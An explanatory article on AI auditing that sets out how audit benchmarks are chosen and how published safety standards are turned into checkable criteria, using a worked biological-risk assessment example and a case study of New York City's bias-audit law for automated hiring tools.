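# AI audits: who sets the benchmarks and how safety standards become audit criteria

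## What an AI audit is and why it needs a benchmark

An AI audit is a structured check on an AI system, or on the company that builds it, by someone who took no part in the work. The auditor compares evidence with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Investors have long relied on audits of company accounts, and shoppers rely on audits of food suppliers. Audits of AI developers are newer, and governments have only recently begun to ask for them. The Illinois legislature passed a bill in 2026 that requires independent audits. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, this requirement sets the bill apart from similar laws in California and New York.

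The White House has taken a softer approach. On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's new term for AI. They agreed that an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether their safety controls work (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they would most naturally audit against.

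An auditor can only report how a company compares with some reference, usually called a benchmark. In auditing, a benchmark can be a statute, a technical standard or a company's own written promise. AI researchers use the word more narrowly, for a set of test questions that they put to a model. A set of questions or attacks for measuring a model is better called a model test.

### The parts of an audit

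Accountants describe an audit as a relationship between three parties. The company is responsible for what is being audited, the auditor examines it, and a third group, such as investors, customers, regulators or a board of directors, relies on the auditor's report because it cannot examine the subject itself. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, notes that two of the three parties can belong to the same organisation, with managers running the operation and the board relying on the auditor's report. The White House accord follows this pattern, since the outside auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board.

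In practice, an audit can have more than three roles. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) adds the party that commissions the audit and the party that takes the measurements, which in AI may be a specialist testing firm. Brown runs BABL AI, which sells AI audits.

An audit has a subject, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model before release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The subject is the company's testing practice. The criteria are checkable requirements that the auditor draws from the promise, for instance that the tests ran before the release date and on the version the public received. The evidence comes from test logs, release records and interviews with staff. The conclusion is the auditor's judgement on whether the company met the criteria, with an indication of how sure the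 auditor is, which depends heavily on how much access the auditor had.

Of the four, the criteria are the easiest to overlook. Yet in the definition used by ISO, the international standards organisation, and reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit*, the purpose of gathering evidence is to determine how far the subject fulfils the criteria. Brown gives the example of a hiring system that "is fair", a statement too vague to audit unless it is replaced with something an auditor can check, such as whether the system selects people from different demographic groups at rates within a stated tolerance, measured in a stated way.

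*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes two tasks in its definition of auditing. One is confirming that a company's statements are accurate, and the other is judging its systems and practices against relevant standards. The benchmark for the first task is the company's own statements, so a developer that promises very little can easily pass that kind of audit.

### Audits and other kinds of check

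Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI* that people who work on AI policy often use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably. Readers may therefore mistake the result of one kind of check for that of another.

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation behind it, and they treat an audit as a specific, more demanding kind of assessment. A model evaluation produces a measurement, such as the finding that a model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks. Somebody must decide what score is too high before anyone can use that figure to judge whether the developer may release the model. Bogen recommends that evaluators set this threshold before they run the test. An auditor may use the measurement as evidence, but must get the threshold from another source.

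In red-teaming, people attack a system to draw out harmful outputs or find weaknesses. Bogen distinguishes two uses of it. A developer looking for unforeseen harms wants many different testers who are free to explore, while specialists following a fixed protocol are better at checking whether a particular safeguard holds. Only the second use comes close to an audit, and even then the testers need a threshold for how much failure is acceptable.

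Certification is a formal statement, usually based on an audit, that an organisation or product conforms to a published standard. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk procedures and documentation. A certificate shows only that the management system conforms to the standard. As Brown notes, a company with excellent governance paperwork can still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs, and an audit of the management system will not detect the bias.

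In a government inspection, public officials do the checking under their own legal authority and can act directly on what they find. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test AI models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. This testing is useful, but it resembles model evaluation more than inspection or audit because it produces findings about a model, not a verdict on whether a company met a standard.

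These checks also differ in who carries them out. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself, through its own staff or people working on its behalf. In a second-party check, a customer examines a supplier. In a third-party check, an outside body with no stake in the result examines the organisation. The accord provides for both first-party and third-party checks, since each company must also form an internal team to confirm that its controls work as intended.

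Insiders have better access than outsiders, and *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a report by the US government agency NTIA, found that their methods were also more mature at the time. NTIA nonetheless concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, since organisations may judge themselves too leniently. Brundage and colleagues write that a company racing to release a model has reason to push its safety team to narrow the scope of its assessment or sign off early.

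Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree that depends on who picks the systems to be examined, who decides the questions and who controls publication. An outside firm that lets its client decide all three is formally a third party but has little independence.

### Accounting standards and auditing standards

Financial auditing rests on two separate bodies of rules, and much of the difficulty with AI audits comes from having only one of them.

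Accounting standards define what correct accounts look like. Many countries use the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Auditing standards set out how to check accounts, including how an auditor should plan the work, how much evidence is enough, and what the report should contain. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards for professional accountants, and a separate oversight board is involved in the process.

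A software company might sell a three-year subscription for $300, receive all the money on the first day and want to report $300 of revenue this year. Accounting standards generally require it to spread the revenue over the three years in which it provides the service, so it should report $100 this year. An auditor who follows the auditing standards will pick a sample of contracts, trace the payments to the bank and ask the finance staff how they booked them. Without the accounting rule, the auditor could still establish that the contract is genuine and that the cash arrived, but whether $300 or $100 is the right figure would be a matter of opinion that more careful checking couldn't settle.

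The AI counterpart of an accounting standard is a safety standard, a published document on what a developer or system should do or achieve. Existing auditing standards carry over to AI fairly well. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance work on subjects other than past financial information, which includes AI systems. For management systems, there is ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), now in its fourth edition.

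The EU's Digital Services Act already applies this method to algorithms. It requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation and moderation systems, and Brown says the European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000. Auditors could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process and followed its own policies. But they had almost no ready criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved, so each firm built its own from the text of the law. Brown's claim that the method was ready deserves some discount, because Brown's firm, BABL AI, had lobbied for it. The admission that the criteria were missing is more persuasive, because Brown sells these audits.

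Others are less sure that the method itself is ready. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit entails. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, found that assessors structure their research inconsistently because the field lacks technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities.

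This conflicts with Brown's view less than it first appears to, because Brown accepts that auditors still need guidance on applying ISAE 3000's general rules on evidence and independence to a system whose answers vary from one run to the next. For example, auditors can't rely on accountants' usual sampling methods to decide how many runs are enough. AI auditors have borrowed the general part of their method from auditing but are still working out the technical part.

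There is much less to borrow for the content of a safety standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports little agreement on what the key risks are or how they might arise, and says that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended. People who set out to build an audit method therefore soon find that they have to write a benchmark as well. The prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes an interview protocol, which is pure method, but also a rubric of best practice for every stage of a system's life, which serves as a benchmark.

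NTIA noted in 2024 that where a consensus standard exists, an auditor can come close to a yes-or-no answer. One contributor to its inquiry thought this essential if auditors are to be liable for false assurance. Without such a standard, the auditor weighs many factors, and readers can make sense of the result only if the auditor discloses the scope and method. Two competent firms could then examine the same developer and reach opposite conclusions that are each correct by the firm's own criteria.

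There is a good argument against making the benchmark too specific. Bogen warns that highly specific checks, though good at prompting action, can crowd out the broad inquiry that finds unexpected harms. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own metrics and change scope as problems emerge, so that companies cannot confine them to a preselected approach. These concerns carry weight because AI changes fast. They affect how detailed the benchmark should be and who may amend it, but even an auditor who explores freely needs a benchmark to explain why an alarming finding counts as a failing.

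### How a government can stand behind an audit

Government support for an audit can take four forms:

1. Order it, so that a company breaks the law by going without one.
2. Name the benchmark, by writing requirements into law or pointing to a published standard.
3. Approve the auditor, through a licence or through accreditation, which is formal recognition by an authorised body that an auditing organisation is competent for a stated task.
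4. Act on the result, for example by demanding repairs, imposing a fine or keeping a product off the market.

A scheme can have some of these without the others. The European platform audits are compulsory and follow a prescribed method, but the auditing firms had to devise much of the benchmark. In June 2026 two members of the US Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft that combines compulsory audits with government approval of the auditor. According to ML Strategies, it would require frontier developers to obtain audits through "independent verification organizations", which are private bodies designated by the government. Virginia's legislature has told a commission to study whether such bodies are feasible and whether measurable metrics for risk exist.

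The White House accord has none of the four in any binding sense. Signing it was voluntary, it created no new regulatory requirements, and Stan notes that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gives a similar summary of the terms. The British government has concentrated on the supply of auditors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. Brown reports £11 million in public funding for innovation in the field, as well as work on a code of ethics and a skills framework.

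If a government orders an audit without naming a benchmark, the company can agree a narrow scope with its auditor and still comply in full. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes this complaint about the accord, which does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. Desai also warns that customers may mistake a limited favourable report for a general endorsement. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but that does not make the warning wrong. Approving the auditors only partly helps, because well-qualified auditors can still apply different criteria. Regulators most need a benchmark when they want to penalise a bad result, because a company can fairly object to a fine for missing an unstated requirement.

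### Who can write the benchmark

Five kinds of organization can write the criteria for an AI audit. A legislature can put them in a statute, as New York City did in 2021 for AI hiring tools, though the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites evidence that the city drew that law too narrowly to change much. A standards body such as ISO can negotiate a standard among experts and interested companies. The developer can write its own criteria, usually as a safety framework, which is a published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The auditor can write criteria for a particular audit, as the firms auditing Europe's platforms did. A government institute that already tests models could use its experience to set thresholds for others to apply. Under the White House accord, the task falls for now to the developers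 that signed it, which have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety.

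## How a published standard is turned into audit criteria

Whoever writes the benchmark, an auditor can rarely apply it as it stands. A published standard has to suit many different companies, so its clauses tend to be general, and somebody must turn them into requirements that an auditor can check at one company. That takes six steps:

1. Choose the clauses that the audit will cover.
2. Split each clause into single requirements.
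3. State what counts as meeting each requirement.
4. Name the evidence to collect and the sample to check.
5. Set materiality, the point at which a shortfall is large enough to change the auditor's conclusion.
6. Write the rule that turns the separate findings into one overall opinion.

Suppose a safety standard contains the clause "The developer shall assess the biological risk of each model before deployment and apply appropriate mitigations." A developer released 12 models in the year under audit. It assessed 11 before release and one nine days after release. Auditors could agree on these facts and still give a pass, a qualified pass or a fail, depending on how the clause was turned into audit criteria.

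The auditor doesn't always do the conversion alone. ISAE 3000, the general standard for assurance work, covers both attestation engagements, in which the company measures itself against the criteria and the auditor checks the result, and direct engagements, in which the auditor does the measuring. Even when the company picks the criteria, the IAASB makes the auditor responsible for deciding whether they are fit to use.

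### Choosing and splitting the clauses

The easiest way for a company to get a favourable report is to keep its weakest area out of the audit. The IAASB suggests that auditors ask what the company wants to exclude and why, and whether the excluded activities are more important and have gone worse than those the audit would cover. Some exclusions are legitimate, such as when only part of a subject has usable criteria. The auditor may then examine that part alone, though the report may need to make clear that it doesn't cover the whole. In the example, the auditor could audit the assessments and leave out "appropriate mitigations". The report would be accurate, but a reader who skipped the paragraph on scope might think that the developer's safeguards had passed. The auditor judges whether an exclusion goes too far.

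Splitting the clause into requirements involves choices that can change the audit's result. The sample clause contains at least four requirements: an assessment exists for each model, it covers biological risk, it came before deployment, and the developer applied appropriate mitigations. If the auditor checks the existence of an assessment and its timing separately, there are 24 checks across the 12 models, and the developer fails one, or 4%. If the auditor combines the two, there are 12 checks and the developer fails one, or 8%. With a tolerance of 5%, the developer passes only if the auditor checks them separately.

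Next, the auditor has to define the terms. "Deployment" could mean release to the public, first access by outside testers or first use by the developer's own staff. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use as well, because a model can cause harm without reaching outside customers. An auditor who took that view might find several of the 12 assessments late. "Before" is also ambiguous. If the tests on the twelfth model finished before release and a manager signed the report nine days after release, an auditor who goes by the date of the tests would find nothing late. The auditor must also decide whether an updated version counts as a new model, and whether a written argument that a model resembles an earlier one counts as an assessment.

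Experienced regulators leave such gaps too. IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2021) describes a hypothetical health regulator that asks hospitals to report the percentage of patients who received "an appropriate care package within 7 days after discharge". The regulator consulted properly, but the measure is still unusable as it stands because it doesn't specify what makes a package appropriate, what counts as discharge, whether the seven days are calendar days or 24-hour periods, or which year's figures should include a patient who goes home at the end of December. The AI example has the same year-end problem. If the developer released the twelfth model on 28 December and assessed it on 6 January, an auditor who looked only at records from the year of release would find no assessment.

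### Testing whether the criteria are suitable

Before accepting an engagement under ISAE 3000, the auditor must check that the criteria have five characteristics (relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability) and that the report's readers will have access to the criteria. The phrase "apply appropriate mitigations" falls short on most of these characteristics.

Relevant criteria produce information that helps readers make decisions. Readers of a biological-risk audit want to know whether the model could give dangerous help to someone who asks for it. The phrase addresses that concern, but if an auditor replaces it with something easier to count, such as "the developer applied at least three mitigations", the criterion will no longer be relevant.

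Criteria are complete when they omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect readers' decisions. The phrase doesn't specify which routes to the model the mitigations must cover, so an auditor might check only the filters on the developer's chat product and miss customers who reach the same model through their own software.

The phrase fails outright on reliability, which means that different auditors in similar circumstances should get reasonably consistent results. One auditor may think it appropriate to block 90% of dangerous requests, while another may insist on 99%. The IAASB states that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria.

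Neutral criteria are free from bias. A developer that decides what "appropriate" means after seeing its own test results can choose a definition that those results already meet. The IAASB tells auditors to take particular care with criteria that a company has written for itself. Criteria also stop being neutral if the company changes them arbitrarily from year to year to remove bad results.

Understandability is harder to judge. Readers will each interpret an ordinary word like "appropriate" differently, but a board of directors might not understand a precise replacement full of the names of technical tests. The IAASB accepts that a report has to balance including enough detail to support a decision with being short enough to follow.

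A company can make the criteria available by publishing them, or the auditor can include them in the report. Criteria that everybody understands, such as measuring time in hours and minutes, need no publication. Biological-risk thresholds may be too sensitive to publish, since they could show an attacker what to aim for. The IAASB allows criteria that only the intended readers can see, provided the report alerts readers to this restriction. A board could then rely on the audit, but the public could not tell how strict the criteria were.

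A stricter replacement might read: "Before release, the developer's safeguards blocked at least 99% of a fixed set of 1,000 prohibited requests." Two auditors could apply that consistently. But the original clause doesn't include the 99% figure, so whoever chose it has written part of the safety standard. Brundage and colleagues would leave such choices to the auditor, whereas under ISAE 3000, an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the readers chose the criteria or helped to choose them. Both positions reflect distrust of a company that chooses the criteria alone.

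Auditors may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law, or from a recognised expert body that followed a transparent process, but the hospital example shows that this presumption fails when the criteria are obviously vague. If nobody can fix the criteria, the auditor must refuse the engagement unless a law requires it, and in that case the auditor cannot claim in the report to have followed ISAE 3000. An auditor who discovers the problem after starting must consider withdrawing and, if the work continues, cannot give a clean opinion. Taken strictly, these rules mean that an auditor should turn down an audit of "appropriate mitigations" until somebody defines the phrase.

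Definitions help readers only if the report discloses them. ISAE 3000 requires the report to identify the criteria, but the IAASB says only that disclosing significant interpretations "may be relevant". That guidance is weak for AI audits, where the auditor's definition of "deployment" could change the result.

### Checking the process or the outcome

The sample clause mixes a process requirement (the developer must carry out an assessment) with an outcome requirement (the remaining risk must be below some level).

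Auditors can usually check process criteria from records, with little room for dispute. But a poor assessment can meet these criteria as easily as a good one. A developer could assess all 12 models on time with a shallow set of questions, pass the audit and release a dangerous model.

Outcome criteria are closer to what readers care about, but they show little about how the developer reached the result. Suppose the late assessment found that the twelfth model posed very little biological risk. All 12 models would then pass an outcome criterion. Yet the developer had offered the twelfth model to the public for nine days without knowing whether it was safe, and next time the result could be worse. Outcome criteria also depend on model tests, which have statistical limits.

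*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* treats process and outcome as complementary but incomplete signals of quality, and its rubric scores both. It doesn't try to prove that better processes cause better outcomes, which would take long-term studies across many fields, but treats this as a widely accepted premise. A pass on process is therefore only indirect evidence that a model is safe. The rubric also includes some vague wording, such as the requirement that a team must have considered "a sufficient number" of risks to get the top score on identifying them.

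In the example, it makes sense to use both. The auditor would check whether the developer completed each assessment on time and by a stated method, and whether the result was below a stated threshold. Reporting the two answers separately would keep a bad result visible even if the paperwork was in order.

### Collecting the evidence

To check the timing of the assessments, the auditor could compare test logs and signed reports with release records. Under ISAE 3000, evidence from outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, documents are more reliable than recollections, and the auditor's direct observations are more reliable than staff descriptions. A public release announcement is therefore a better source for the date than a manager's memory. Collecting more evidence may not make up for its poor quality.

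Before looking at any dates, the auditor has to check that there were 12 models. A developer that forgot to assess a model may also have forgotten to list it, so the auditor should compare the developer's list with public announcements and the models that customers can use.

With only 12 models, the auditor can check them all. If the auditor picked four at random to save time, the chance of missing the late one would be 8 in 12, or about 67%. The report would probably record no exceptions, even though the facts were the same. The IAASB leaves the sample size to the auditor's judgement. It also warns auditors against telling the company too much about the timing of detailed checks, because the company could then predict them.

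An auditor who can establish when an assessment was done may still need an expert, such as a biologist, to judge its quality. ISAE 3000 lets auditors use outside experts but leaves the auditor solely responsible for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) amended its rules on using such experts.

### Setting materiality and forming an opinion

A shortfall is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people who rely on the report. Materiality therefore depends on who the readers are and what they need to know. It also depends on the size of the shortfall, how many people it affected, and whether the company acted deliberately, broke a law or crossed a stated threshold. Several small shortfalls can together be material.

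IAASB discusses a case much like the AI example, in which an organisation complied with nine provisions of a law and broke one. It does not say what the auditor should conclude. The auditor must judge how important the broken provision is and how it relates to the others.

Having decided what is material, the auditor chooses among four types of opinion:

- An unmodified opinion, or pass, means that the company met the criteria "in all material respects".
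- A qualified opinion means that it met them "except for" a stated problem, which is material but limited in its effects.
- An adverse opinion, or fail, means that the problem is both material and pervasive. A problem is pervasive if, for example, it extends beyond particular parts of the subject or affects a substantial proportion of it.
- A disclaimer means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to reach an opinion and the gap could matter widely.

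The 12 models can produce any of the first three.

| How the auditor reads the clause | What the auditor treats as material | Opinion on the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must have a working procedure for assessing models before release | Failures in more than 10% of releases | Pass, because one failure in 12 is 8.3% |
| The developer must assess each model before release | Any late assessment, with its effects limited to that model | Qualified pass, "except for" the twelfth model |
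| The developer must never expose the public to an unassessed model | Any such release, because it defeats the purpose of the clause | Fail |

Of the three opinions, the qualified pass best fits the facts given. The pass is hard to reconcile with the word "each" in the clause. A 10% tolerance might suit an audit of expense claims, but a reader worried about biological weapons may care more about one dangerous model than about the other 11 together. To justify the fail, the auditor must show that the problem is pervasive, and one model in 12 is not obviously a substantial proportion. That would be easier if the late model was the developer's most capable and most widely used. Still, each auditor could make a coherent argument in writing, and ISAE 3000 requires only that the file let another experienced auditor understand the important judgements, not that the other auditor agree with them.

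A full audit covers many clauses, so the auditor also needs a rule for combining the findings. The rule could require the company to meet every requirement, require it to meet a minimum share, or fail it for missing any one of a few critical requirements. Averaging is the most dangerous option for AI safety, because a high score for documentation could offset a low score for a model that helps people make weapons. Bogen's advice to set thresholds before running a model test applies here too, because an auditor who chooses the tolerance and the combining rule after seeing the findings can choose the result.

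The opinion also depends on the exact statement under audit. Suppose the developer reports that it assessed 11 models before release and a twelfth nine days after. It has broken the clause, but its statement is true. If the terms of the engagement specifically require an opinion on the statement, ISAE 3000 allows the auditor to give a clean opinion, with an added paragraph that draws attention to the disclosed breach. A headline that the developer "passed its audit" would then be misleading.

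### Reasonable and limited assurance

Two auditors can use the same criteria and materiality and still do very different amounts of work. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The auditor then gives an opinion in positive form, such as that the developer complied with the clause in all material respects. Some risk of error remains because auditors check selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

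In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The opinion is worded negatively, stating that nothing came to the auditor's attention that suggests the developer failed to comply. For the 12 models, reasonable assurance might involve tracing every assessment to its original test logs and checking whether the release system can block a model that nobody has assessed. Limited assurance might involve interviewing the safety team and reviewing a summary table. If the table gave dates only by month, the auditor could easily miss a nine-day delay.

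Limited assurance ranges from slightly more than trivial comfort to just short of reasonable assurance. The IAASB doesn't express either level as a percentage, so the auditor decides how much work is enough, and a limited assurance report must summarise what the auditor did. Vague criteria are unacceptable at both levels, and materiality is the same because readers' needs don't change. An auditor who finds a sign of a material problem must investigate it at either level. A company may not switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because the evidence for the higher level is unavailable.

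Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for AI developers, which depend largely on how much the auditor must take on trust from the company. They describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. An auditor working at the first level could confirm that the developer's records show 11 assessments before release, but would find it harder to show that nobody had altered them.

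### Reporting facts without an opinion

An agreed-upon procedures engagement avoids most of these judgements. The auditor and the client agree on a list of checks, and the auditor carries them out and reports the results. IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020) sets the rules for this work. Because the engagement is not an assurance engagement, the auditor gives no opinion and readers draw their own conclusions.

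For the 12 models, the agreed check might be to compare the date on each assessment report with the date in the public release log. The auditor would report that the assessment date was earlier in 11 cases and nine days later in one. The three auditors who disagreed about the opinion would all report this in much the same way. The rules are designed so that different practitioners who perform the same procedure should get equivalent results. The IAASB therefore prefers verbs such as "compare", "trace" and "recalculate". It warns against "material" and "significant", which readers can interpret differently, and against "evaluate" or "test" when the report doesn't specify what the auditor did.

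Most of the discretion now lies in the choice of checks. A developer could ask the auditor to compare dates but not to check the quality of the assessments. The auditor must refuse procedures that are clearly unsuitable for the purpose, such as those the client selected to bias readers. But the report must state that the auditor makes no claim about whether the procedures were appropriate, and that further procedures might have revealed other matters. The accountants' international ethics code doesn't require the auditor to be independent for this kind of work, although a law or contract may.

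Agreed-upon procedures are therefore most useful when the criteria are still unsettled and the readers are experts. A regulator with its own biologists could ask for the dates and test logs and reach its own view. A hospital deciding whether to use the twelfth model would get the same facts but would have to work out for itself whether the nine days mattered.

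## Benchmarks fixed by law: New York City's hiring audits

In 2021, the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which requires a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated tools that employers use to decide whom to hire or promote. The city's rules set much of the audit criteria by specifying the groups that the auditor must compare and the formula for comparing them. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

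The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that an employer may use a covered tool only if it has had the tool audited within the past year, published information about the audit and notified candidates. Most employers lease their tools from software vendors, but the law places the duties on employers because the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere.

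### The formula

Some tools select candidates, for example by deciding who gets an interview. For these, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The auditor then calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 400 men and 250 women apply for a job, and the tool moves 120 of the men and 60 of the women forward. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80. The men have the highest selection rate, so their ratio is 1.

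Other tools only give each candidate a score. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of everyone in the sample and replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of each group that scored above the median. If 210 of the 400 men (52.5%) and 115 of the 250 women (46%) scored above it, the women's ratio would be about 0.88.

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. Employers already use these categories in reports to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws.

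### A measurement without a pass mark

The law sets no minimum for the impact ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.30 complies by publishing that figure, and this law does not stop it from using the tool. The law's drafters expected publicity to reduce bias, because job seekers would avoid employers with biased tools and vendors would improve their products to keep customers.

Readers of the audits have borrowed a pass mark from the federal four-fifths guideline. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The city's formula produces the ratio this guideline uses. In the example, the women's ratio of 0.80 just meets the threshold, and it would have fallen to 0.79 if the tool had moved forward one fewer woman.

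The EEOC has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb". An employer whose ratio falls below 0.8 can still defend its tool by showing that it measures something relevant to the job, and meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee that an employer will win a discrimination case. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) notes that critics also call the threshold arbitrary. But employers and vendors know that a ratio below 0.8 can attract regulators and lawyers, so they have good reason to aim above it even though the city doesn't require them to.

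### What a fixed formula gains and leaves out

Two auditors with the same data will get the same impact ratio, whereas they could disagree about whether a company has met a clause requiring "appropriate mitigations". The calculation also takes little work because it needs only counts of applicants and results. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm built to automate it. A common formula also lets outsiders compare results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, combined the results of 116 audits in one dataset covering many tools and auditors, though this took them hundreds of hours because employers publish in different formats and the city keeps no central collection.

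The rules are much looser about the data that go into the formula. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that auditors must still decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and may leave out certain time periods if they disclose the omission. Employers that use the same vendor's tool may also pool their data. If the employer in the example added its 650 applicants to a pool of 65,000, its results would barely affect the published ratio, even if the tool worked far worse for women there than elsewhere.

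Missing answers can matter just as much. Suppose another 100 applicants to the same employer left the question about sex blank, and the tool moved ten of them forward. The women's true ratio would be 0.67 if all 100 were women and 0.92 if all were men, but the published figure would be 0.80 either way. Gerchick and colleagues found that many audited tools could have ratios below four-fifths once missing data were taken into account.

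For scoring tools, the median may be the wrong cutoff. An employer with 650 applicants might interview only the top 65. If those were 50 men and 15 women, the women's ratio for interviews would be 0.48, but the ratio in the audit would still be 0.88. Gerchick and colleagues complain more generally that the required metrics do not reflect how employers use the tools.

An auditor may also exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, since a ratio based on few people can vary widely by chance. Wright and colleagues found that employers had left out 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

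The audit doesn't cover age or disability. The first hiring-algorithm case that the EEOC settled, in 2023, involved a system that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit under the New York formula could have given that system a ratio of 1 for every group it measured.

The formula also doesn't measure how well a tool finds suitable workers. A program that picked applicants by coin toss would score close to 1 over a large enough sample. The law doesn't require employers to publish the same figures for human recruiters, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 can't tell whether a person would have been fairer.

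### What employers published

Wright and colleagues looked for the audits a few months after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. Only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

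These early results covered employers that tend to hire Cornell graduates. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Later searches found more audits, but the total remained small. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had located 44 reports, and they found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

About 5% of the employers (18 of 391) published an audit report, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them had to publish. The rate would be 90% if 20 of the 391 used covered tools, and 9% if 200 did. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may use one in a way that falls outside the law, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell from a missing report whether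 the employer complied. Some employers also published when they may not have needed to, including one that posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall short of it. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and Wright and colleagues could not establish why. Selective publication explains this pattern better than a market full of fair tools does, although the evidence doesn't prove that employers hid bad results.

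### Why so few reports appeared

The best-supported explanation is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and references 30% each, must get an audit. If it changes these weights, which outsiders can't see, to 35% for the score, 35% for the interview and 30% for references, it no longer needs one, even though the software is the same.

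Wright and colleagues sent a survey to the employers in their sample, and 23 of the 26 that completed it said the law didn't apply to them. That is a small group with an obvious interest in the answer. Groves and colleagues reached a similar view by interviewing 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Their interviewees were mostly people trying to make the audits work, and some auditors declined to take part, but the text of the rules supports their conclusion.

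Fear of lawsuits probably kept some employers from publishing their reports. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and when Wright and colleagues wrote, no federal body had offered to protect employers that published. They calculate that the fine for not publishing could reach $547,500 a year and argue that a lawsuit could cost much more. But according to the EEOC's announcement, its age discrimination settlement was $365,000, less than the maximum fine for a year. Not publishing is therefore cheaper mainly for employers that don't expect the city to fine them.

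Other employers may have had practical trouble. The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using AI hiring tools even without enforcement. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such systems for New York jobs. In those cases the law changed what employers did without producing an audit. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fair the human decisions that replaced the tools were, and nobody was required to measure that.

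### How the city enforced the law

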